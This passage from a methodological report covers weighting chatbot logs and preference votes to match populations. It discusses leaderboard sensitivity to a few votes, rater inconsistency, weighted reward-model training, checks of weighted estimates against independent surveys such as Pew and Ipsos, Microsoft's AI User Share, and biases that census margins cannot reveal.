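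HUMAINE's results are also harder to interpret because its participants picked their own topics. Magistral may have done well with young people because of what they asked. This is a problem for a developer who wants to know whether older people dislike the model's style, but not for an estimate of overall satisfaction, since people's questions are part of how they use a chatbot.

Frauen and colleagues also assume that, for a given prompt, the chance that someone votes doesn't depend on which answer they prefer. The assumption fails if people vote mainly when an answer annoys them.

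The Arena data don't identify voters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out, so a researcher can't tell whether one person voted many times or divide that person's weight among their votes. If a fan of one model belongs to a group with a weight of 2.5 and votes 40 times, that person counts as 100 votes instead of 2.5.

HUMAINE let people take part once for each stratum they belonged to, and again in later rounds, but its model has no term for the individual participant. The model therefore treats two votes by the same person as independent, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

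### Rankings that depend on a few votes

First place on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

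| Leaderboard | Human votes | Removed votes that change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

On Chatbot Arena, two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied for first. The second-placed version had lost once to a model ranked 43rd and once to a model ranked 45th, and removing those two votes put it first. Of the five rankings, MT-bench's was the least sensitive to removing votes. MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, while the other four rely on prompts and votes from the public.

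Removing votes at random affects the ranking much less. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 runs. The two-vote result therefore mainly shows that the top models were nearly tied. Chatbot Arena can also treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Under that rule, it took 29 removals, still only 0.05% of the votes, to change the group tied for first.

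In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found similar fragility in the same Chatbot Arena data. Reversing three votes or adding nine was enough to change which model ranked first.

Large weights could make this worse. Removing vote n moves the scores by roughly

wₙ × (yₙ − pₙ)

multiplied by a factor that depends on the two models and the rest of the data. The term in brackets measures surprise. If the scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss has 19 times the influence of a win. The weight then multiplies that influence. In the log of 1,000 users in the previous section, older people without a degree had a weight of 3.37 and young graduates had 0.34, so an equally surprising vote from the first group would move the scores ten times as far.

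Suppose A leads B by 510 votes to 490. If every vote counts once, you would have to remove 21 of A's votes to put B ahead. If the weighted totals are also 510 and 490 but some of A's voters have a weight of 3.37, removing six of those voters is enough. You can't tell from the design effect whether a ranking depends on so few people.

Weights based on what voters say about themselves would also make a leaderboard easier to manipulate. Earlier work cited by Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million could change the top of Chatbot Arena's rankings. With weighting, someone promoting a model could claim to belong to the group most underrepresented among voters, and each fake vote would count several times.

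Before announcing a winner, a researcher should check whether the ranking stays the same without the most heavily weighted and most surprising votes, and with a lower limit on the weights. If the ranking changes, reporting a tie is safer.

### Votes without a stable preference

Weighting corrects for who votes, but it assumes that each voter would express the same preference again, which is not always true.

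*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items on a scale of about 100 points. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One PRISM participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

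Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to the same prompt and answer. They judged that 57% showed no real preference, usually because the exchange was too trivial to have an opinion about, and that another 32% showed opinions formed on the spot. For example, a participant gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

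These figures probably overstate the problem for preference votes. A person in a stricter mood may score both answers 20 points lower and still choose the same one. The PluriHarms result also comes from only seven pairs of similar prompts and 100 people.

Inconsistency can still change a collective judgment. Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But the link may partly result from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

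Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how consistent people were. Demographic weights therefore can't remove unstable votes, but they are also unlikely to give those votes systematically more weight.

If inconsistency did vary by group, even correct weights could give the wrong result. Suppose half the population is under 40 and 60% of them prefer A, while 65% of older people prefer B. B should win with 52.5%. Now suppose half of the older people choose at random. The share of older people voting for B falls to 57.5%, and A wins the weighted vote with about 51%, even though older people have the correct total weight.

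Random votes tend to cancel out within a group, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that some errors may not. Paid raters who work under similar stress may all start to prefer, for example, more emotionally validating answers. Neither averaging over more raters nor applying demographic weights would remove a shift they all share. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no data on whether such shifts occur.

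For a chatbot study, the simplest check is to show some people the same pair of answers again later, with the order reversed. If many of them choose the other answer the second time, the researcher should fix the question or drop the least meaningful comparisons before computing any weights.

### Weights in reward-model training

Developers also use preference votes to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If young people cast most of the votes, the reward model mostly reflects their preferences.

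*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that whether raters need to be representative depends on their role. Raters who only apply the developer's own standards do not need to be. Representativeness matters most when raters decide on the public's behalf, because their authority then comes from resembling the public.

A developer who wants representative raters can put the weights into the quantity that training minimises:

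−Σ (Wᵢ ÷ Nᵢ) ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The sum runs over all votes. Wᵢ is the voter's population weight, Nᵢ is the number of votes that person cast, r is the reward model's score, and σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). This is the negative of the weighted Bradley–Terry likelihood, except that the scores belong to individual answers instead of whole models.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested weights of this form on PRISM. It used direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and applies a similar formula to the language model itself. The weights come from a hypothetical lottery that picks panels of 145 raters. Each panel matches US adults on seven characteristics, to within a relative tolerance of about 10%, and a rater's weight is their chance of being picked. Because every possible panel roughly matches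 the population, the weighted raters do too. Like IPF, the method needs only margins.

The team trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on all 57,750 comparisons without weights, a second on the same comparisons with weights, and a third on a single panel's comparisons. GPT-5.2 then judged which version's answers better followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, and the panel version beat it 61.8% of the time.

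The gain from weighting is small, and demographics may not explain all of it. The weighted version also gave all raters equal influence before applying the demographic weights, while the unweighted version gave more influence to raters who made more comparisons. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

The panel's larger gain is harder to explain by representativeness. Sana and colleagues prove that the loss minimised in weighted training is the average of the losses for all possible panels. If only the demographic mix mattered, the weighted version should therefore do about as well as a typical panel. The team trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The panel's training set was also a tenth of the size, so each comparison came up about 20 times instead of twice. The ranking held when they shortened the panel's training, so the extra repetition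 is a less likely explanation.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tried a simpler approach with models that detect offensive language. They simulated a population split equally between people who are quick to take offence and people who are slow to, and gave each tweet six labels from the slow group but only three from the quick group. They then restored the balance by duplicating the quick group's labels. The model's predicted probabilities matched the population's views about as well as if the original labels had been balanced. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the method clearly helped only on tweets that divided opinion.

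This is an easy test for weighting because the simulated labels in each group came from the same distribution as the rest of that group's opinions. Real voters may differ from the rest of their group. Neither study trained a separate reward model or used votes from a deployed chatbot, so the effect of population weights in those settings remains untested. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters is also untested in those settings.

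Even a correctly weighted reward model applies the same compromise to everyone. In the example with models A and B, it would learn a slight preference for B's answers, although 60% of people under 40 prefer A's. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses such disagreements by learning both what groups' preferences have in common and how they differ. The paper reports win rates up to 20% higher than an earlier method that trains a separate reward model for each group and optimises for the worst-off one. The earlier method performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, as older people often are in chatbot data.

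## Testing the weighted estimate against an independent survey

Raking forces a log to match the census on age and education, so comparing those shares with the census again shows only that the raking worked. To test whether the weighted log describes what people do with chatbots, a researcher has to compare it with a measurement of behaviour that was not used to compute the weights, usually a benchmark survey.

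### What counts as independent

A survey that supplied any of the margins, as the travel survey did in Beijing, can't serve as the benchmark. The researcher must also not have weighted on the outcome being tested. Finally, the survey must recruit people through a different channel from the one used to collect the chat data. If a researcher collects chat histories through a crowdwork site and then surveys people on the same site, both groups probably use AI more than other people of their age, so the two figures can agree even though both are wrong.

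A survey can be independent for one outcome but not for another. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou bases her weights on Pew's adoption rates and, for industry, on the Real-Time Population Survey, which economists use to track AI adoption, so neither source can confirm the make-up of her weighted sample. Her results can still be tested against Pew's figures on which chatbots people use, because she didn't weight on those.

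Like the margins, the survey has to match the log in population, period and definition. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. An August log would therefore seem to contradict a March survey even if both were right.

The definition of use can matter just as much. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in which 50% used AI in their work, 28% did so at least a few times a week, and 13% did so daily. If 30% of the workers in a log use a chatbot for work several times a week, that share is close to the poll's 28% but far from its 50%.

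### Running the test

1. Before looking at the survey's results, write down the outcomes to compare, the subgroups, and the largest acceptable error for each.
2. Compute the error before and after weighting.
3. Combine the sampling error of the log with that of the survey.
4. Repeat the comparison for the subgroups.
5. Leave out one margin at a time and see whether the remaining ones recover it.

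The first step prevents a researcher from reporting only the outcomes that happen to match. It also helps the researcher avoid reading too much into a chance mismatch, because on average one of every twenty outcomes tested at the 95% level will fail even if the weighted log is accurate for all of them.

In the log of 1,000 users, raking lowered the estimate of work use from 48.0% to 38.6%. Suppose that 30% of people in an independent survey of 1,000 adults say they use the chatbot for work, and that the researcher accepts errors of up to 5 points. Weighting cut the error by about half, from 18.0 points to 8.6, which is still above the 5-point limit.

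The survey's standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, and the bootstrap standard error of the weighted log was about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(1.4² + 1.8²) = 2.3 points

The difference is 8.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 13. A gap this large would occur by chance in only about 2 of 10,000 tests, so 38.6% isn't compatible with the survey. Most surveys also have unequal weights, but a design effect of 1.5 in this one would widen the interval by only about half a point at each end.

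Weighting still helped, because the weighted figure is closer to the truth than the raw one as long as the true share is below 43.3%, the midpoint between them. The true share could be above that only if the survey were at least 13 points too low.

The census margins in this example allow estimates from 36% to 40%, so a better table of age by education can't close the gap between the weighted estimate and the survey. The remaining explanations are that people in the log differ from others of the same age and education, that the survey measured something else, or that the survey was inaccurate.

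A difference that could be due to chance does not show that the weighted estimate and the survey agree. If 36% of the survey's respondents had reported work use, the gap would be 2.6 points, with an interval from −2 to 7. That interval includes both no error and errors above the 5-point limit. With a log of 10,000 users and a survey of 4,000 people, the same percentages would give an interval from about 0.7 to 4.5 points, so the estimate would be slightly too high but within the limit.

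### Subgroups and missing margins

Suppose the survey's overall figure of 30% breaks down into 44% among people under 40 and 21% among older people, while the weighted log gives 47% and 33%. The gap for younger people is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap for older people is about 12 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 19. The researcher can therefore focus on older people. The few in the log may be unusually keen users, or many of them may still have jobs.

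Comparing subgroups can also reveal errors that cancel out in the overall figure. If the survey showed work use of 59% among younger people and 25% among older people, its overall figure would be 38.6%, the same as the log's. But the log would still be 12 points too low for younger people and 8 points too high for older people.

The last step leaves a known census figure out of the weighting and checks whether the weighted log reproduces it. Graduates make up 60% of the unweighted log, against a census target of 40%, and weighting on age alone raises their share to 63%. Under-40s make up 70% of the unweighted log, also against a target of 40%, and weighting on education alone raises their share to 72%. Since weighting on either variable moves the other further from its target, there is little reason to expect weighting on both to correct an imbalance in an unrecorded characteristic, such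 as interest in technology.

Recovering the missing margin would be encouraging but not conclusive, because age, education and income are related in ways that may not extend to what people type into a chatbot. This check can't replace the survey, but it is free and can expose a problem before the survey begins.

### A weighted AI survey that passes on one product and fails on another

The same comparison is possible with real data on AI users. Zou's weighted survey gives the share of AI users who had used each assistant in the past month. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives the share of all adults who ever use each one. The polling company Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults which assistants they had used in the past week. Dividing Pew's figures by 49%, the share of adults who use chatbots, and Ipsos's figures by 50%, the share who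 had used any AI service, roughly converts both to shares of AI users, the same base as Zou's.

| Assistant | Zou: past month, June | Pew: ever use, February | Ipsos: past week, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 90% | 62% |
| Gemini | 77% | 49% | 42% |
| Copilot | 35% | 35% | 22% |
| Claude | 34% | 12% | 6% |
| Meta AI | 21% | 29% | 16% |
| Grok | 20% | 16% | 10% |

Anyone who used an assistant in the past month should also count as someone who ever uses it, so Zou's past-month figures should be no higher than Pew's ever-use figures. This holds for ChatGPT and Copilot. But compared with Pew's figures, Zou's is nearly three times as high for Claude and 28 points higher for Gemini.

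Some of this could be growth between February and June. Epoch AI's *Claude usage rose* (2026) shows that past-week Claude use increased from 3.0% of adults in early March to 4.3% in early April. But even if the number of Claude users had doubled since Pew's survey while the total number of chatbot users stayed the same, Pew's 12% would have risen only to 24%. More likely, people who take paid online studies try more AI products than others of the same age and education. A researcher who had checked only the ChatGPT estimate would have concluded that the weights worked.

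### When weighting makes predictions worse

Researchers have tested standard weighting much more thoroughly on social media data, with discouraging results. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) used tweets from 6.06 million people to predict the health of 2,041 American counties. They had official figures for deaths from heart disease and suicide, and survey figures for life satisfaction and the share of adults in poor or fair health, none of which they had used to create the weights.

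The team weighted each county's Twitter users to match census figures and summarised the language of the weighted group. It then trained a statistical model on nine tenths of the counties and predicted the outcomes in the rest. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual figures, averaged over the four outcomes, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Weighted on | Average correlation |
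|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.640 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| All four, by raking | 0.541 |
| Income, with repairs | 0.677 |

Weighting on education helped a little, weighting on gender made almost no difference, and weighting on age made the estimates much worse. For life satisfaction, weighting on age cut the correlation from 0.445 to 0.239. Raking on all four variables, as a pollster might, would have given worse results than using no weights.

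Giorgi and colleagues traced the damage to two problems. Twitter doesn't record its users' demographics, so the team had to infer them from language, and its models' estimates for unusual people were too close to the average. The median inferred age in the typical county was 22, compared with an estimate of about 29 from Pew's surveys for Twitter users nationally and a census median of 39. The few people whom the model placed in the older groups therefore received very large weights.

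The other problem was that some counties had only about 100 users, whom the team had to divide into 11 age bands. Education may have caused less trouble because it had only two categories.

The researchers then tried three repairs. They stretched the inferred ages and incomes to match the national profile of Twitter users. They also merged neighbouring categories until each contained at least 50 people. Finally, they added a few imaginary users with the same demographic mix as the census, so the share of group g in the sample became

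(users in group g + k × census share of g) ÷ (all users + k)

where k is the number of imaginary users. Suppose one of a county's 100 users belongs to an age band that makes up 10% of the population. That person's weight would normally be 10. With k = 10, the adjusted sample share is 2 ÷ 110, or 1.8%, and the weight falls to 5.5.

With all three repairs and income as the only weighting variable, the average correlation rose to 0.677. The correlation for life satisfaction rose most, from 0.445 to 0.542. The team chose the settings that performed best on these outcomes, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

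Chatbot researchers who infer age or occupation from conversations should expect similar trouble. Using ages that users state themselves would avoid the first problem but not the second. The test is also limited because correlation shows whether the method ranks counties correctly, not whether its estimates are at the right level. The correlation would be the same if every county's estimate were 20 points too high, so a chatbot study should compare the percentages themselves.

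### Microsoft's AI User Share

Microsoft publishes the best-known attempt to turn usage logs into a population figure. Its AI User Share estimates how much of a country's working-age population uses AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, define it as

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of the population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

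The first term comes mainly from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect usage data. The researchers count visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and exclude anyone with under 90 minutes of activity in a month. The 90 minutes include all recorded activity, not just AI use, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

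In countries where few people share their data, the team mixes the local figure with the global average. If a country's sharing rate is half the global rate, the two figures get equal weight. This makes the estimate more stable but pulls it towards the global average, even if the country is unusual.

To calculate the device term, Misra and colleagues divide the number of PCs and tablets by the working-age population, then rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. A value of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that 55% of people have a computer.

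To add phones, the team assumes that AI use splits between phones and computers in the same way as general internet traffic. It then subtracts people who use both. For example, if 16% of people use AI on a computer and 12% on a phone, the total is 16% + 12% − (16% × 12%), or about 26%. The subtraction assumes that using AI on one device is independent of using it on the other. People who use it on one are probably more likely to use it on the other, so the method subtracts too few people and makes the total slightly too high.

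The 2025 paper put the United States at 26.3%. According to Hwang (2026), the figure then rose from 28.3% at the end of 2025 to 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026. The latest release, from September 2026, gives 33.0% for the second quarter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

Misra and colleagues checked the original estimates against Google searches for ChatGPT and international rankings of AI readiness. Both comparisons can support the order in which the estimates rank countries, but not the level of the estimates. Surveys are a better test of the level.

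### Comparing it with national surveys

The first quarter of 2026 is the best period for a comparison because Pew and Ipsos both ran surveys then. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) covers a poll designed with the research group Epoch AI. The participants come from a panel recruited through randomly chosen addresses, so people can't sign themselves up (Epoch AI, 2026). Two other American figures are based on different definitions of use. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports weekly use in May, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports on a Census Bureau survey that asked about whole households.

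| Source | Period | Population | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | January–March 2026 | Ages 15–64 | Used a generative AI product in the period | 31% |
| Pew | February 2026 | Adults | Ever uses a chatbot | 49% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | Adults | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | Adults | Used an AI platform in the past week | 65% |
| Census Bureau | June 2025 | Adults | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |

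Microsoft's figure is 18 or 19 points below those of the first two surveys. Definitions could explain part of the gap, but two of the differences should make Microsoft's figure higher than the surveys'. First, Microsoft leaves out people over 64, who use AI least. If Pew's figure covered only people aged 18 to 64, it would rise from 49% to about 56%, judging by its rates for each age group. Second, Microsoft counts anyone who used AI during the period, while Ipsos counts only the past week.

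Another difference could help explain why the survey figure is higher than the estimate. Microsoft leaves out AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Someone who only uses an AI assistant in a word processor might therefore answer yes to a survey without being counted in the estimate.

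Microsoft's list includes ChatGPT, so looking at ChatGPT use alone helps separate differences in definition from bias. Ipsos found that 31% of all adults had used ChatGPT in the past week. If weekly use varies with age as it does in Pew's survey, the share among people aged 18 to 64 is about 36%. By that estimate, more people used ChatGPT in one week than Microsoft counts for all the products on its list over three months, a difference that AI features in other software can't explain.

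AI User Share is probably too low for the United States, unless many survey respondents exaggerate their AI use. One plausible cause is that phones account for a larger share of chatbot use than of general web use, which would make the mobile adjustment too small. Another is that people who own Apple computers use AI more than Windows users do. Published figures don't show how much each contributes.

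The estimate may still be useful for tracking change. Microsoft's series and the surveys both show American use rising. But a trend is reliable only if the bias stays constant, and the bias will change if people move from computers to phones.

### Why internal checks are not enough

Microsoft has also produced estimates for every American county. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that combines each county's usage data with its age structure, its urban or rural status, and data from neighbouring counties. The team then multiplies all the county estimates by the same number so that their average equals the national figure. The resulting estimates are 32.9% for metropolitan counties and 16.2% for rural ones.

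To test the model, the researchers removed one state at a time and predicted its counties' values from the other states. The predictions correlated at 0.88 with the full model's estimates and differed from them by 2.0 points on average. That is a close match, but both sets of estimates come from Microsoft's data. If the true national share were 50%, the county estimates would be over a third too low on average, and the correlation would still be 0.88.

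The county study acknowledges that no independent figures on AI use exist at county level and that its checks can't rule out a bias shared by all counties. It also notes that surveys, like its own estimates, show higher use among young adults. This agreement supports the estimated age pattern but not the overall level of use. Splitting a weighted chatbot log in half and showing that the halves agree would also fail to detect a bias that both halves share.

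### When the survey is wrong

Surveys have errors too. SSRS's figure for weekly use is 15 points above the one from Ipsos two months earlier. AI use was growing, but a jump of that size in two months is hard to believe, so differences in wording or in the choice of participants probably explain some of it. It is better to name two or more surveys before seeing the results, because a researcher who chose afterward could pick whichever one agreed with the log. If the surveys differ by 15 points, they can't be used to test whether an estimate from the log is accurate to within 5.

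Small shares are hard to check even with a good survey. In Epoch AI's series, Claude use rose from 3.0% of adults (only about 60 respondents) to 4.4% in ten days and was 4.3% three weeks later. Combining several waves gives a steadier benchmark, provided use isn't changing quickly.

Some people answer surveys carelessly. In its October 2026 survey, Epoch AI (2026) included an AI service that doesn't exist, and Ipsos removed everyone who claimed to have used it. This check catches people who tick boxes at random, but not those who misremember or don't know that a tool they use contains AI.

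Misremembering could explain part of the gap in the example. Suppose 75% of people who use the chatbot for work say so, and 5% of the others wrongly say they do. Then

true share = (reported share − 5%) ÷ (75% − 5%)

and a reported 30% corresponds to a true share of 36%. The log's 38.6% would be compatible with that. The researcher can't simply assume these error rates, though, because almost any gap will disappear with the right assumptions.

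Measuring them requires survey answers and logs from the same people. Anthropic has linked the two for Claude users, and researchers can also survey people who donate their chat histories. The researcher asks each person whether they used the chatbot for work in the past month, then checks that month's log. Someone who says yes but has no work conversations may have misremembered or used another chatbot, so the question has to name the product. The researcher also has to check the conversation labels, because the answer and the label can differ even when the person's memory and the log are both accurate. For example, a student might call an essay "work" when the researcher's classifier calls it "education".

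Nonresponse is a more awkward problem because it can bias both sources in the same direction. Even when researchers pick a panel's addresses at random, people decide whether to join and answer. People who avoid technology may be missing from both an online panel and the log. The two estimates would then match but both be too high.

The risk is greater when people volunteer for a survey, as Zou's participants did. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey from late 2025, 3,382 of 5,660 participants (60%) had used AI in the past week. Three months later, the figure in the randomly recruited Ipsos panel was 50%, although AI use was rising. The gap suggests how much the sample can matter, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 60% is a count before weighting and the pollster weighted its results to registered voters. Still, a log estimate that matched the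 first survey could easily be 10 points too high.

### What a survey can check

Surveys are best for checking things people know about themselves and don't mind reporting, such as which chatbots they use, roughly how often, and whether they use them for work. For example, Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* (2026) reports that half of employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. A researcher can compute the same figure from logged conversations if the log covers most of each person's AI use.

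People are less able to say how many messages they send or what share of them are about cooking. They may also hide sensitive uses, such as asking about an illness or using a chatbot as a companion. For those topics the log may be more accurate than the survey, so a difference between them doesn't show that the weights failed.

Existing surveys collect little data on the quality of individual answers. To check a weighted preference ranking, the researcher has to run new survey questions, showing randomly recruited people the same pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. In the previous section's example, model A won 54% of the raw votes against model B and 48% after weighting. If 1,000 people each cast one vote and 48% chose A, the margin of error would be about 3 points, small enough to reject the raw figure. This would test whether the voters were representative, but to test whether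 their prompts were too, participants would have to write their own.

Ratings need a similar approach, since users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on so few answers. A survey could ask a random sample of users, including those who never click either button, to open their most recent conversation and rate the last answer. This would measure users' satisfaction but not the accuracy of the answers. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may be happy with a wrong answer, so an expert would have to read the answers to check them.

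## Bias that the margins do not show

A weighted log can match the census on every published total and still fail when tested against a survey. People of the same age and education differ in ways the census doesn't record, such as how much they enjoy new technology. These differences can affect both whether someone ends up in a chatbot log and what they do with the chatbot.

### The condition that makes weighting work

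Weighting gives the right answer if, within each cell, being in the data is unrelated to the outcome. For example, among people aged 40 and over without a degree, those who use the chatbot for work must be as likely to appear in the log as those who don't. The weights can make up for the log having few people from this cell, but only if those people are typical of the cell.

*Theory and practice in non-probability surveys* (Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) compares this problem to drawing causal conclusions without an experiment. A doctor who uses hospital records to find out whether a drug works has to account for everything that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Similarly, a researcher with a convenience sample has to account for everything that affects both who is in the sample and the behaviour under study.

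Some algebra shows what happens when the condition fails. Cell j contains a share πⱼ of the population, and a fraction fⱼ of its people are in the log. Of those in the log, a share aⱼ use the chatbot for work. Of everyone else in the cell, a share bⱼ do. The cell's true rate is therefore

fⱼaⱼ + (1 − fⱼ)bⱼ

Post-stratification gives the cell the right weight but uses aⱼ as the rate for everyone in it. The error within the cell is

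aⱼ − [fⱼaⱼ + (1 − fⱼ)bⱼ] = (1 − fⱼ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

and the error in the overall estimate is

Σ πⱼ(1 − fⱼ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, derive the same quantity for surveys that some people don't answer. The difference aⱼ − bⱼ is the within-cell bias. If the log covers 1% of each cell, 99% of that difference remains in the estimate, even though every cell has the right weight. The difference can't be calculated from the log, because bⱼ describes only people who are not in it.

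### A log full of enthusiasts

The log of 1,000 users from the earlier sections had a work-use rate of 48.0% before raking and 38.6% after. Suppose that technology enthusiasts make up half of the users in every cell of the log but only 20% of the same cell in the population. Within each cell, their rate of work use is 30 percentage points higher than other people's.

| Cell | Enthusiasts | Others | Rate in the log | True rate |
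|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 75% | 45% | 60% | 51% |
| Under 40, no degree | 55% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| 40 and over, degree | 65% | 35% | 50% | 41% |
| 40 and over, no degree | 35% | 5% | 20% | 11% |

The log overstates work use in every cell by the excess share of enthusiasts multiplied by the difference in behaviour:

(50% − 20%) × 30 points = 9 points

The true figure is therefore 29.6%, 9 points below the weighted estimate of 38.6%. Raking removed the 9.4 points of error that came from age and education, but not the 9 points from enthusiasm. The remaining error would explain almost the whole gap between the weighted log and the survey in the previous section, where 30% of respondents reported work use.

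For such an imbalance to arise, enthusiasts have to be four times as likely as others in their cell to end up in the log. They reach that ratio if they are only about 1.3 times as likely to pass each of the five filters described at the start of this report, from choosing the product to allowing researchers to use the data.

The usual checks don't reveal this bias. Age and education match the census, and the design effect is still 1.76. The bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 35% to 42%, which doesn't include the true figure. With 100,000 users, the interval would shrink to about a third of a point on either side of 38.6%. A census table that combines age and education wouldn't help, because enthusiasts are equally over-represented in every cell. Adding another demographic variable, such as occupation, would help only to the extent that it predicts who is an enthusiast.

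The size of the bias depends on what the log is used to estimate. If enthusiasts ask for recipes as often as everyone else, the weighted log gives the right figure for recipes, but it can still be badly wrong for other estimates.

### Ratings from annoyed users

Whether users rate an answer can depend on how satisfied they are with it, which is what the ratings are meant to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and users are satisfied with 80% of them. They rate 1% of the answers they like and 5% of those they don't. The company receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so the observed approval rate is 44%.

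Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that a rating exists depends on what the rating would have been. If the same figures hold in every demographic group, each group shows 44% approval, so weighting the groups to census margins still gives 44%.

The distortion has a simple form in odds:

observed odds of approval = true odds × (response rate when satisfied ÷ response rate when dissatisfied)

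In the example, the true odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio of response rates is 1 to 5, so the observed odds are 0.8 to 1.

If satisfaction differs between groups, weighting changes the estimate but does not remove the bias. Suppose younger and older people each account for half of the answers, and younger people are satisfied with 90% of theirs and older people with 70%. With the same response rates, observed approval is 64% among the young and 32% among the old. Giving each group half the weight raises the overall figure from 44% to 48%, still far below the true 80%. The ratings also exaggerate the difference between the groups, from 20 points to 32.

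Ratings can still be useful for comparing versions of a chatbot. If a new version satisfies users 85% of the time, observed approval rises from 44% to 53%. The comparison works only while the ratio of response rates between dissatisfied and satisfied users stays the same. If a redesign makes the thumbs-down button easier to find and dissatisfied users become seven times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, observed approval falls from 44% to 36% with no change in the answers.

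Real ratings are just as ambiguous. Users of the AI reviewer of research papers mentioned earlier upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%, so 60% of votes were positive, which suggests 60% approval. The true figure would be 88% if dissatisfied users were five times as likely to vote as satisfied users, and 43% if satisfied users were twice as likely to vote as dissatisfied users.

### How a million users can be worth 160

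Researchers may hope that a very large log makes up for these problems. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it usually doesn't. His starting point is an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average:

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

To derive it, we give every person in the population a value R, which is 1 if they are in the data and 0 if not. The error equals the covariance between R and the outcome, divided by f, the fraction of the population in the data. The covariance is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the middle term, √((1 − f)/f).

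The first term, ρ, measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person is in the data and the outcome. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. Random sampling typically keeps it within about 0.00006 of zero for a population of 250 million. Nothing keeps it that small when people select themselves into the data.

The middle term measures data quantity. It is zero when the data include everyone and grows as the fraction of the population included shrinks. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the population says yes. If everyone behaved identically, σ would be zero, and data from one person would be enough to give the population average.

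Suppose a log contains one million of a country's 250 million adults, half of all adults use chatbots for work, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.4%, the middle term is √249, or 15.8, and the error is

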